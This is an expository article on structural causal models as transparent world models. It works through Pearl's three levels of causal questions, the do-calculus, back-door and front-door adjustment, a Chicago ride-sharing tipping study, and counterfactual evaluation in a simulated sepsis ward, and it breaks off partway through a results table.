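# Structural causal models as transparent world models

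## What a structural causal model is and what can be read from it

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of what causes a system's behavior. It lists the system's variables and gives each one an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some random background influence. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what an action would do, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. An SCM is also an unusually readable kind of world model.

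The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. In artificial intelligence the term now covers video generators, robot simulators and the planning components of game-playing agents. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on what it should mean. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a workable definition: a model that takes the history of interaction with an environment and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the aspects relevant to the task may change. The actions matter most here, because a system may learn which observations tend to occur together and still predict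 wrongly when someone intervenes. The Shanghai team therefore require a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention as well.

Most current world models are neural networks that compress their input into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and compute predictions from it. The predictions can be very good even when nobody can tell which of the numbers, if any, represents a wet road. The Shanghai team grant that weaker interpretability is acceptable in a model built for prediction if its forward simulation is accurate. They also warn that a generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control because it has not preserved the causal structure. Building an SCM, by contrast, starts with somebody naming the variables.

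### The definition

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a package of four things:

- a set V of variables that the model explains (the "endogenous" variables);
- a set U of background variables, or background noise, whose values come from outside the model (the "exogenous" variables);
- a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, of the form v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, its "parents", and u for the noise that enters this equation;
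- a probability distribution P(U) over the noise.

Each function is a mechanism. All the randomness comes from the noise variables U. Once their values are set, the equations determine every other variable, provided that no chain of causes loops back on itself. Bareinboim and colleagues assume throughout that there are no such loops.

The equations determine the causal graph, which has a point for every variable in V and an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the equation for B. By convention, a double-headed arrow connects two variables whose equations share a noise term. The graph shows which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence, so many SCMs have the same graph. A missing arrow from A to B is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct effect, whereas an arrow allows a direct effect of any size.

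The "←" in these equations differs from an equals sign because rearranging an equation can change what the model predicts under an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two dice, U1 and U2, of which an observer learns only the sum X and the difference Y. One model has X ← U1 + U2 and Y ← U1 − U2. Another keeps the equation for Y but has X ← 2·U1 − Y. The two models give the same X and Y for every roll. If someone forces Y to be 0, X is unaffected in the first model and still equals ten with probability 1/12. In the second, X becomes 2·U1 and equals ten with probability 1/6. An analyst may rearrange a regression equation freely, because it only summarises data. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, equations are structural when the system they form also defines what would happen if one removed or replaced some of them.

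An SCM is transparent in the sense that a reader can inspect which variables it contains (and so which it omits), which arrows connect them, which equation sets each variable, and which assumptions about the noise it includes, such as which noise terms are independent of one another. A critic can dispute each of these modeling assumptions separately. Pearl (2019) writes in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that this transparency lets analysts judge whether the assumptions are plausible on scientific grounds or whether further assumptions are needed.

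An SCM can be readable and still be wrong, though its readability makes errors easier to find. It can also be only partly transparent. If a modeller specifies the graph but not the equations, or uses neural networks as the equations, readers can inspect the arrows but not the mechanisms.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop SCMs, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what we can learn about one thing by observing another. The second, doing, covers what would happen if we took some action. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened in a case that has already turned out another way. Bareinboim and colleagues answer questions at all three levels using one invented medical example, which is small enough to work through by hand.

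It has three variables, each either 0 or 1: Z (the patient has hypertension), X (the patient receives a certain drug) and Y (the patient survives). There are four noise variables. Ur is natural resistance to the disease, which nobody records, and Uz, Ux and Uy stand for whatever else affects hypertension, treatment and survival. The equations are:

- Z ← 1 if Ur = 1 and Uz = 1; otherwise 0.
- X ← 1 if Z = 1 and Ux = 1, or if Z = 0 and Ux = 0; otherwise 0.
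- Y ← 1 if X = 1 and Ur = 1, or if X = 0, Ur = 1 and Uy = 1, or if X = 0, Ur = 0 and Uy = 0; otherwise 0.

The noise variables are independent of one another. A quarter of patients have natural resistance (Ur = 1). Uz equals 1 with probability 0.95, Ux with probability 0.9 and Uy with probability 0.7.

In this model, only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95% of them do. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. So the drug helps the resistant quarter of the population and kills everyone else. The graph runs from Z to X to Y, with a double-headed arrow between Z and Y because Ur appears in both of their equations.

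**Seeing.** An analyst who has the hospital's records but doesn't know the equations can compare how treated and untreated patients fare. Hypertension occurs in 0.25 × 0.95 = 23.75% of patients, so the treated share is 0.2375 × 0.9 + 0.7625 × 0.1 = 0.29. Treated patients survive only if they are resistant. Resistant, treated patients with hypertension make up 0.2375 × 0.9 = 0.21375 of the population, and those without hypertension make up 0.0125 × 0.1 = 0.00125. The survival rate among the treated is therefore (0.21375 + 0.00125) / 0.29 ≈ 0.74.

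The untreated 71% consist of 3.5% who are resistant and 67.5% who are not. Their survivors make up 0.035 × 0.7 + 0.675 × 0.3 = 0.227 of the population, so the survival rate among the untreated is 0.227 / 0.71 = 0.32. From the records alone, the drug appears to save lives.

**Doing.** Suppose a health official orders that everyone receive the drug. The operation do(X = 1) represents this order by replacing the equation for X with the constant X ← 1, leaving the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. Hypertension no longer affects treatment. By the third equation, a patient with X = 1 survives exactly when Ur = 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, the constant is 0 and the probability of survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. Treating everyone therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points compared with treating no one, although in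 the records survival was 42 points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones.

The gap comes from who gets treated. About 74% of the treated patients are resistant, against 5% of the untreated and 25% of the population. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. It raises the chance of treatment, through hypertension, and also the chance of survival. The do-operation removes the effect of resistance on treatment. A randomised trial does the same by assigning the drug at random, and would find the same 0.25 and 0.40. Under the physicians' actual practice, 0.215 + 0.227 = 44% of patients survive, more than under either of the official's uniform orders.

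**Imagining.** Wang and colleagues use a bet from an earlier textbook to illustrate how this level differs from the last. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip; you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. But imagining takes into account what happened on this particular flip. You guessed heads and lost, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

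In the medical example, the corresponding question is whether the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can settle this, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. The SCM can be used to answer it in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

The first step is to infer the noise from what happened. The four noise variables take two values each, which makes sixteen combinations, and the equations yield "no drug, death" in only four of them. These four have a total probability of 0.483. Dividing each one's probability by that total gives its probability given that the patient went untreated and died.

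| Ur (resistance) | Uz | Ux | Uy | Probability beforehand | Probability given no drug and death | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0236 | 0.049 | dies |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4489 | 0.929 | dies |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.007 | survives |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.015 | survives |

The second step changes the equation for X to X ← 1, as before. The third step recomputes Y with the updated noise probabilities, which fills in the last column. The patient survives only in the two resistant rows, which have a combined probability of 0.0105 / 0.483, or 2.2%. This is far below the 25% for the population at large because a patient who died untreated almost certainly had no resistance. By the same procedure, only 10.8% of the untreated patients who survived would have survived the drug.

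The first step is easy with sixteen combinations, but in larger models it takes the most computation. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) explains that this step requires working backwards through the equations, from outcomes to the noise that could have produced them, and that the resulting distribution is usually more complicated than the original. In the table, for example, Ur and Uy start out independent, but among untreated patients who died, each determines the other, because the resistant patients all have Uy = 0 and the rest all have Uy = 1. The procedure does not depend on the subject matter, and *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) prescribes the same three steps for learned traffic simulators.

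In their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues consider the main drawback of SCMs to be that every variable must be determined by its causes and the noise, since such relationships are often hard to establish. For example, a modeller who knows that 30% of non-resistant patients survive untreated would still need an equation that determines, for each setting of the noise, which of them survive.

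### Modularity

For both official orders, the calculation replaced the equation for X but kept the old equation for Y. This is legitimate only if mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption is usually called modularity, though Wang and colleagues prefer "autonomy", and "invariance" is also used. Without it, a modeller would have to write a new set of equations for every action under consideration, and the old equations would not help in writing them.

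Modularity is a different assumption from independence of the noise. In the drug example, the equations for hypertension and survival share the term Ur, so the random influences on the two are not independent, but the do-operation still works. It is also possible for the noise terms to be independent while intervening on one mechanism changes another.

An intervention in a real system may change more than the variable it sets. Wang and colleagues point out that giving a treatment may change how patients behave, or how anyone measures the outcome. If patients compelled to take the drug skipped half their doses, the third equation would no longer describe them, and 0.25 would be the wrong forecast. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has raised this objection to economic models in particular, because a policy may alter many other things in the system, some of which nobody foresaw. Pearl (2014),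 in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that this is a badly posed query. If a policy has side effects, one should ask about the policy with its side effects, and not about a clean do(X = x). The reply seems logically right, but the person asking still has to know what the side effects are, and Cartwright's complaint was partly that this person often doesn't.

### Where the idea comes from

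The graphs come from the path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921. The do-operation has its roots in economics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo asked what would happen to consumption if a government adjusted its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. He answered by modifying the equation for income while keeping the equations for consumption and private investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation altogether. In the 1990s Peter Spirtes and colleagues, and Pearl, represented this in graphs by removing every arrow into the manipulated variable. Bareinboim and colleagues report that Pearl credits the connection to a slide in a lecture Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. Pearl went on to build the theory of counterfactuals around this connection.

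That is largely Pearl's own account. Economists tend to trace a somewhat different history from the same origin. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto credit Haavelmo with making precise economists' old habit of varying one input while holding the others fixed, and discuss the limits of methods that rely only on the information in a graph.

### Who supplies the model

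Bareinboim and colleagues invented the whole model in the drug example, so every question had an answer and there was nothing to check. Outside a few fields such as molecular biology or Newtonian physics, they consider it "essentially hopeless" to arrive at a reasonable, fully specified SCM. Most practical work starts from partial knowledge, typically a graph.

Even the choice of variables is open to argument. In the discussion beneath Hammond and colleagues' post, a reader objected that someone has to divide the world into parts before anyone can talk about causes, and that an AI system might divide it differently from a person. The reader imagined a sprinkler meant to run whenever a violet cube lies on the lawn. The owner puts down a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to the owner but not to the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. Hammond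 and colleagues replied that variables form a reference frame. Once people agree on how to measure and set each variable, the causal relations among them are the same for whoever runs the experiment. But the owner and the sensor never shared a variable, and Hammond and colleagues accepted that causal models do not solve this problem, any more than ordinary language does.

Data can test some of an SCM's assumptions. If a graph implies that two variables are independent once a third is known, a dataset can contradict it. But in his paper on Haavelmo, Pearl cautions that only "a tiny portion" of the assumptions behind an SCM can be tested this way, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, data from one level leave some questions at the next undetermined. The remaining knowledge has to come from scientific theory, controlled experiments or algorithms that bring their own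 assumptions. An SCM's conclusions are therefore conditional on its assumptions. Anyone using a model to guide action has to ask who supplied its variables, graph and equations, and how they were checked.

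## Predicting an action from passive data: shared rides and tips in Chicago

The equations in the drug example made it possible to predict the effect of a treatment order with a few lines of arithmetic. An analyst who has only the hospital's records may not be able to predict it, because data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues call this the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

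For every SCM, there is another that generates the same passive data but predicts a different result for some intervention. In the drug example, we can build one by replacing X in the survival equation with the rule that physicians use to set X. Each patient still has the same blood pressure, treatment and outcome, so the hospital's records do not change, but the drug no longer has any effect. An order to treat everyone would leave survival at 44% in the new model, whereas the original predicts 25%.

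A similar construction can hide a real effect. Bareinboim and colleagues take two fair coins, U1 and U2, each showing 0 or 1. In the first model, X equals U1 and Y equals U2. In the second, X is 1 when the coins match, and Y is 1 if U1 = 1, or if X = 1 while U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. That last combination never occurs without intervention, because X is then 1 only when the coins match. In both models, a passive observer therefore sees two independent variables, each equal to 1 half the time. Forcing X to 1 leaves the chance that Y = 1 at one half in the first model but raises it to three quarters in the second. A larger passive sample would not distinguish the models, because both give every passive observation the same probability.

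### Reading independence off a graph

The rival drug model has a different graph. The ordinary arrow from X to Y is gone, and a double-headed arrow connects them because the unrecorded influences on prescribing also enter the survival equation. An analyst willing to assert that nothing unrecorded directly affects both prescribing and survival can rule this model out. Analysts usually state such assertions in the graph.

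A graph and a set of passive data identify an effect if every SCM with that graph and those data gives the same answer for it. Bareinboim and colleagues show that passive data identify the effect of every intervention when no two variables share noise. When some variables do share noise, as hypertension and survival do in the drug example, passive data identify only some effects. To find out which ones, one has to read from the graph which variables are independent of each other.

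The rule for doing so is d-separation, which Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, state for graphs with double-headed arrows. A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. A set of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path contains a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B, and M is in the set;
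- the path contains a collider A → M ← B, and neither M nor anything downstream of M is in the set.

A double-headed arrow counts as having an arrowhead at each end. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the variables are independent given that set in every distribution the graph allows.

In a chain or a fork, the two outer variables become independent once we know the middle one. If a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, then once we know a patient's blood pressure, knowing whether they took the drug does not help us predict their risk of a stroke. Colliders have the opposite effect. Two dice are independent, but once we know that they add up to ten, a four on one die means a six on the other. An analyst therefore cannot simply adjust for every variable in the dataset, because adjusting for a collider creates a correlation where there was none.

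### Back-door adjustment

Two paths connect treatment (X) and survival (Y) in the drug graph. One is the arrow X → Y, the effect the health official wants to know. The other, X ← Z ↔ Y, starts with an arrow pointing into X. Pearl calls this a back-door path, and it accounts for the misleading survival figures. Hypertension (Z) is the middle of a chain on this path, from resistance to hypertension to treatment, so knowing Z blocks the path.

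The derivation takes three steps. Start by splitting patients according to hypertension:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

The drug has no effect on whether a patient had hypertension to begin with, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z). And among patients with the same value of Z there is no open back-door path left, so it makes no difference whether an official imposed the treatment or a physician chose it, and P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). The result contains only quantities that the records supply:

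P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the records, every treated patient with hypertension survives, as do 1.64% of treated patients without it. Weighting these rates by the proportions of patients with and without hypertension gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, the same result as the full equations. For untreated patients, the survival rates are 70% with hypertension and 30.7% without, and the same calculation gives 0.40. The analyst doesn't need to observe resistance, because it influences treatment only through hypertension.

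The misleading 74% is an average of the same two survival rates with different weights. It weights each group by its share of the treated patients, 73.7% of whom have hypertension. The adjustment uses each group's share of the whole population instead.

A set of variables qualifies for back-door adjustment if it blocks every back-door path from the treatment to the outcome and contains nothing downstream of the treatment. Researchers in many fields were using the adjustment formula long before Pearl stated this criterion, which they can use to choose the variables to adjust for.

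### Front-door adjustment

In the same graph, resistance is an unrecorded common cause of hypertension and survival, so no adjustment set exists for the effect of hypertension on survival. The effect can still be identified because hypertension affects survival only through the drug.

Nothing confounds hypertension and treatment, so we can read the effect of one on the other directly from the records: 90% of patients with hypertension get the drug, against 10% of those without. We already know the drug's effect on survival from the back-door adjustment, which gave 25% survival with the drug and 40% without. Survival would therefore be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 26.5% if everyone had hypertension, and 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 38.5% if nobody had it. Yet in the records, 97% of patients with hypertension survive and only 28% of the rest. Hypertension is a sign of resistance, but the main effect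 of causing it in someone would be to make them more likely to get a drug that lowers their chance of survival.

This is front-door adjustment. Write X for the treatment, M for the variable in between (the mediator) and Y for the outcome. The method requires that M intercept every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path from X to M be open, and that X block every back-door path from M to Y. Then

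P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The inner sum is a back-door adjustment for the effect of M on Y that adjusts for X, and x′ runs over all the values X takes in the population. If the equations are linear, the formula reduces to the effect of X on M times the effect of M on Y.

### The do-calculus

Both derivations replaced expressions containing "do" with expressions without it. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules that allow such replacements. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W stand for any disjoint sets of variables, and each rule applies if a d-separation condition holds in a graph with some arrows deleted.

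1. Ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W together d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into X are gone.
2. Treating an action as an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are gone.
3. Ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into X are gone, along with the arrows into every member of Z that has no directed path to W in what remains.

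The back-door derivation used rule 3 to drop the drug from P(z | do(x)) and rule 2 to turn do(x) into x. Rule 2 requires deleting the arrows out of the treatment, which leaves exactly the back-door paths, so rule 2 and the back-door criterion use the same test.

Shpitser and Pearl prove that the calculus is complete, meaning that if the graph and the passive data identify an effect, some sequence of these rules will produce a formula for it. They also give an algorithm that returns either the formula or the part of the graph that makes one impossible. When it finds no formula, no other method can find one from the same graph and data, because two SCMs exist that share both but give different values for the effect.

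The simplest case in which identification fails is when a treatment and an outcome share a hidden common cause and no variable lies between them. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph. In both, 25% of the treated and 80% of the untreated recover. If everyone were treated, 62.5% would recover in one model and 25% in the other. Completeness assumes that the equations may take any form. Someone who assumes more, for example that all effects are linear, can sometimes identify an effect that the graph alone does not.

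### Do shared rides lower tips?

Many Uber and Lyft drivers believe that agreeing to share a ride makes passengers tip less. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, used front-door adjustment to find out whether agreeing to share has this effect or whether the passengers who agree would tip less anyway. Their data, which the City of Chicago publishes, cover 95,670,449 rides in 2019.

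Passengers on either app could order a solo ride or, for a lower fare, authorise the company to put a stranger in the same car. They authorised sharing on 19.5% of rides. The app found someone to share with on 70% of those rides, and the passenger rode alone on the other 30%. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of rides ordered as solo and on 8.7% of rides where they had authorised sharing.

Frugality is the obvious confounder, because frugal people are more likely to choose the cheaper option and less likely to tip. The dataset has no information about passengers, so back-door adjustment is not possible. Bellemare and colleagues therefore took authorising a shared ride as the treatment X, sharing the car as the mediator M, and tipping as the outcome Y. Whether an authorised rider shares the car depends on who else nearby is heading the same way, how many drivers are free, and an algorithm. Frugality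 should have little effect on this once time and place are taken into account.

The time and place of a ride can affect both the chance of a match and the tip. When a Chicago Cubs game ends, thousands of people request rides from the same streets, which makes a match more likely but also worsens traffic, and bad traffic may lower tips. The regressions therefore compare rides with the same origin, destination and two-hour slot, and also control for the full fare. With 77 areas of the city and 4,380 slots in the year, there are almost 26 million possible combinations of origin, destination and slot.

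With these controls, the estimated effect of authorising in an ordinary regression is a drop of 6.28 percentage points in the chance of a tip. The front-door estimate combines two regressions. In the first, authorising raises the chance of sharing by 67.7 points. In the second, which holds authorisation fixed, sharing lowers the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. Multiplying the two effects gives −0.78 points. The ordinary regression suggests that authorising costs the driver 14 cents a ride, while the front-door estimate is just under one cent. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from who chooses to share. On these figures, selection accounts for about seven-eighths of the 6.28-point gap that remains after the controls.

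They repeated the exercise with fewer controls. Effects on the chance of a tip, in percentage points, were:

| Controls | Ordinary comparison | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, time and place | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Time and place only | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Fare only | −9.8 | −0.6 |
| None | −11.7 | −0.4 |

The front-door estimate is small in every row, though the largest is more than three times the smallest. Sampling error is negligible with this many rides, so any serious error has to come from the assumptions. Mistakenly leaving authorisation out of the second regression would also have made a large difference. When Bellemare and colleagues left it out deliberately, the estimate grew in size to −4.0 points, because sharing a car then also indicated that the rider had chosen the cheap option.

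### Whose tips the estimate is about

The front-door formula requires P(y | x′, m) for every combination of X and M. But nobody shares a ride without having authorised it, so there is no tipping rate for that combination, and the effect of authorising on the average passenger is not identified. This violates overlap, the requirement that the data contain every combination of values the formula uses.

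The data can still identify the effect on the passengers who did authorise sharing. Had they not done so, they would have ridden alone. If authorising affects tips only through sharing the car, they would then have tipped as authorised passengers do when no match turns up. And if matching is as good as random among them, the unmatched ones are a fair sample of the whole group. So

effect on those who authorised = P(tip | authorised) − P(tip | authorised, rode alone)

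As an example with invented numbers, suppose the app matches 70% of authorised riders, and that 10% of matched riders, 12% of unmatched riders and 20% of riders who never authorised leave a tip. Authorised riders then tip 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6% of the time. The naive gap between them and riders who never authorised is 10.6 − 20 = −9.4 points. The effect of authorising on those who authorised is 10.6 − 12 = −1.4 points, which doesn't depend on the 20% figure. The other 12 − 20 = −8 points are the difference between customers who authorise and those who don't.

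Glynn and Kashin (2018) had shown in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* that this holds whenever people can decline a treatment after signing up but cannot get it without signing up. They point out that it could help in designing studies where withholding a treatment would be unethical. In an earlier draft of the ride-sharing paper, *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2021) presented their estimate from the same data as the average effect across all riders, and only later settled on the narrower reading.

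The narrower reading matters for policy. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that companies might raise drivers' tips on shared rides by making sharing the default. But a default would mainly change the behaviour of people who now ride alone, and the data do not identify how sharing would affect their tips. They may dislike company more than the average Uber Pool customer does, and tip less because of it.

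### What one has to assume

An effect estimated from passive data depends on at least five assumptions. In the ride-sharing study they stand as follows.

- The graph is correct. In particular, no arrow runs from authorising to tipping except through sharing. Data cannot refute the bare front-door graph, which implies no independence among its three observed variables and so is compatible with any pattern of authorising, sharing and tipping.
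- No one has omitted a confounder. Frugality may affect authorising and tipping, but nothing unrecorded may affect both matching and either of the other two. Researchers can check whether matched and unmatched riders look alike in the variables they have. They cannot check the ones they lack.
- There is overlap. This is the one assumption that an analyst can verify by counting, and here the count showed that it failed for the average effect.
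- The intervention is well defined. Tapping a button to save money and finding the button already pressed are different events, and may lead to different tips. A dataset that contains only one of them says nothing about the other.
- There is no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Strictly speaking this is false here, since each passenger who authorises sharing makes a match likelier for others nearby. If everyone authorised, the matching rate would climb well above 70%. An experiment that varied the share of authorised riders by neighbourhood could measure this, but the 2019 data were not designed to.

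The fare gives some reason to doubt the first of these. Bellemare and colleagues argue that it is not a second mediator, because passengers see the prices before they choose. But the price a passenger pays depends on the choice, and American tips usually scale with the bill. The paper describes the fare as locked in once the passenger authorises sharing, but elsewhere cites Uber's terms as saying that the discount applies only if a match occurs. Passengers who authorised sharing but rode alone paid $9.36 on average, compared with $13.39 for those who did not authorise it, though the first group's trips may have been shorter. If they did get a discount, authorising sharing lowers the bill whether or not anyone else gets in. In that case, the estimate describes the effect of sharing's inconvenience at a given fare, and the driver's total loss could be larger.

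Bellemare and colleagues used simulations to see how much a broken assumption would bias the estimate. In one, the treatment had a true effect of 0.50, which ran through two separate mediators. Leaving one out gave a front-door estimate of 0.25, the part of the effect that ran through the other. In a second simulation, with a true effect of 0.25, the hidden confounder also influenced the mediator. Front-door adjustment still did better than the naive regression when this influence was weak. The two were about equally wrong when the confounder affected the mediator twice as strongly as it affected the treatment, and beyond that the front-door estimate was worse. Researchers can't observe the confounder in real data, so they can't measure whether its influence on the mediator is weak enough for front-door adjustment to do better.

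### Objections, and a comparison with an experiment

Economists have made little use of front-door adjustment. In Pearl's standard example, smoking is the treatment, tar in the lungs is the mediator and cancer is the outcome. As Bellemare and colleagues report, the economist Guido Imbens objected that smoking may cause cancer in ways that bypass tar, and that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer. Either would invalidate the method. Imbens also complained more broadly that convincing applications were hard to find.

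The ride-sharing study is meant as an answer. A company's algorithm sets the mediator's value, largely from time, place and demand, so a hidden cause of both matching and tipping is much less plausible than a hidden cause of both tar and cancer. But no property of the algorithm rules out the bypass. A passenger who expected company and got the car to herself might tip out of relief.

The paper has no randomised trial of ride-sharing to check its answer against. Glynn and Kashin did have a trial, the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, in which the treatment is signing up for a job-training programme, the mediator is attending, and the outcome is earnings. Bellemare and colleagues report that the front-door estimates come close to the experimental ones. They come close even though Glynn and Kashin state that the front-door assumptions do not hold for job training. People choose whether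 to attend, and whatever leads them to attend may also raise their earnings. Glynn and Kashin derive formulas for the resulting bias, which let an analyst compare it with the bias of ordinary adjustment and sometimes narrow the range of possible effects. The comparison with the trial is encouraging, but one close result under assumptions known to be false is weak evidence about how the method performs elsewhere.

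The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, objects to the framework more generally. Gelman doubts that the do-operator makes sense "as a general construct", but gives his reasons in earlier posts rather than in the review. He discusses graphs at more length and describes them as qualitative, because an arrow is either there or not, while most of the work in statistics is about how large an effect is and how it varies. In the comments, while discussing attempts to learn graphs from data, Gelman adds that everything is connected to everything else in the problems he has worked on. The remark also applies to identification, which depends on missing arrows. If every pair of variables in a graph had a hidden common cause, almost no effects could be identified.

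Pearl responded by asking whether one can make progress on applied causal problems "without dealing with identification". Gelman replied that he had never suggested this and that causal inference requires identification, so the two seem to disagree less on this point than their exchanges imply. Widening the class of actions can answer part of the worry about the do-operator. Few real policies hold a variable at a constant value, and Bareinboim and colleagues describe an extension of the do-calculus to policies that depend on other variables or involve chance. The extension does not determine which policy a dataset is informative about.

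Gelman holds that causal work needs both kinds of model, and the Chicago study supports this. Bellemare and colleagues could learn from the graph that they should multiply two effects, but not how to compare a ride from Wrigley Field at ten at night with one from O'Hare at noon. Their estimate ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 points depending on how they made such comparisons.

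## Asking what would have happened to one patient: a simulated sepsis ward

A randomised trial could have shown Bellemare and colleagues how authorising a shared ride changes tips on average, but not whether a particular passenger who left no tip would have left one after riding alone. Experiments do not settle such questions, because two models can predict the same results for every experiment and still imply different outcomes for individuals.

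Suppose a fair coin flip, U, stands for everything about a patient other than the treatment. In model A, the patient survives if the coin lands heads, with or without treatment. In model B, untreated patients survive on heads and treated patients survive on tails. In a trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients would survive under either model. Yet the treatment has no effect on any patient in model A, while in model B it saves half the patients and kills the other half. A bigger trial could not distinguish the models, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

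### What a trial says about individuals

A trial does put limits on the answer. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, notes that a yes-or-no treatment can affect a yes-or-no outcome in only four ways: a patient may die either way, survive either way, survive only if treated ("saved"), or survive only if untreated ("killed").

Write p1 for the survival rate among treated patients in the trial and p0 for the rate among untreated ones. The treated survivors are the saved plus those who survive either way. The untreated survivors are the killed plus those who survive either way. Subtracting one from the other gives

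share saved = p1 − p0 + share killed

The share killed cannot be negative, so the share saved is at least p1 − p0. It is also at most p1, because saved patients survive when treated, and at most 1 − p0, because they die when untreated. Hence

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

When both survival rates are 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.5. Model A is at the lower limit and model B is at the upper limit.

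In the hypertension example, a trial would show 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it. These rates imply only that the drug saves between 0% and 25% of patients and kills between 15% and 40%. The full equations show that it saves 7.5% and kills 22.5%.

To get a single number, an analyst needs a further assumption, usually monotonicity, which means that the treatment never harms anyone (or, for a harmful treatment, never helps anyone). If the treatment kills nobody, the share saved is exactly p1 − p0, a result that Wang and colleagues use to show what such assumptions let an analyst conclude. For the coin, monotonicity selects model A. For the hypertension drug, an analyst who saw only the trial might assume that the drug never saves anyone and conclude that it kills 15%. The trial results are compatible with that figure, but the true one is 1.5 times as large.

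Experiments can measure some counterfactuals. Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* describes a procedure in which a doctor first records which drug a patient would have chosen and then assigns one at random. This measures a treatment's effect on the people who would have taken it anyway, the kind of effect the Chicago study estimated. Experiments still can't measure the share saved, because it depends on two outcomes of the same patient.

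### A ward with a missing vital sign

Hospitals would face the same problem, repeated over many decisions, if they wanted to know whether a computer's treatment advice would have saved patients who died. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) studied this problem in a simulated ward for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment advice came from reinforcement learning, in which a computer searches for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. Testing such a policy on real patients is dangerous, so analysts usually evaluate it from the records of patients treated without it.

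Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each time step the physician can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home, for a reward of +1, once all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient dies, for a reward of −1, when at least three signs are out of range. If neither happens within 20 steps, the reward is zero. A fifth of patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose fluctuate more.

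Oberst and Sontag designed the experiment so that the learned policy would fail. The simulated physicians knew exactly how the simulator worked and which patients had diabetes, and they chose the best treatment except for a random departure 5% of the time. The computer received the records of 1,000 of their patients with glucose and diabetes deleted. From these it estimated how likely each action was to lead from one recorded condition to another. These probabilities define a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The computer then calculated the best policy for this MDP. It treated any action missing from the records as fatal, so its policy never chose one.

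They repeated the whole exercise 100 times, and also ran it with nothing deleted. The average rewards were:

| | Glucose and diabetes deleted | Nothing deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' policy, from the records | 0.31 | 0.31 |
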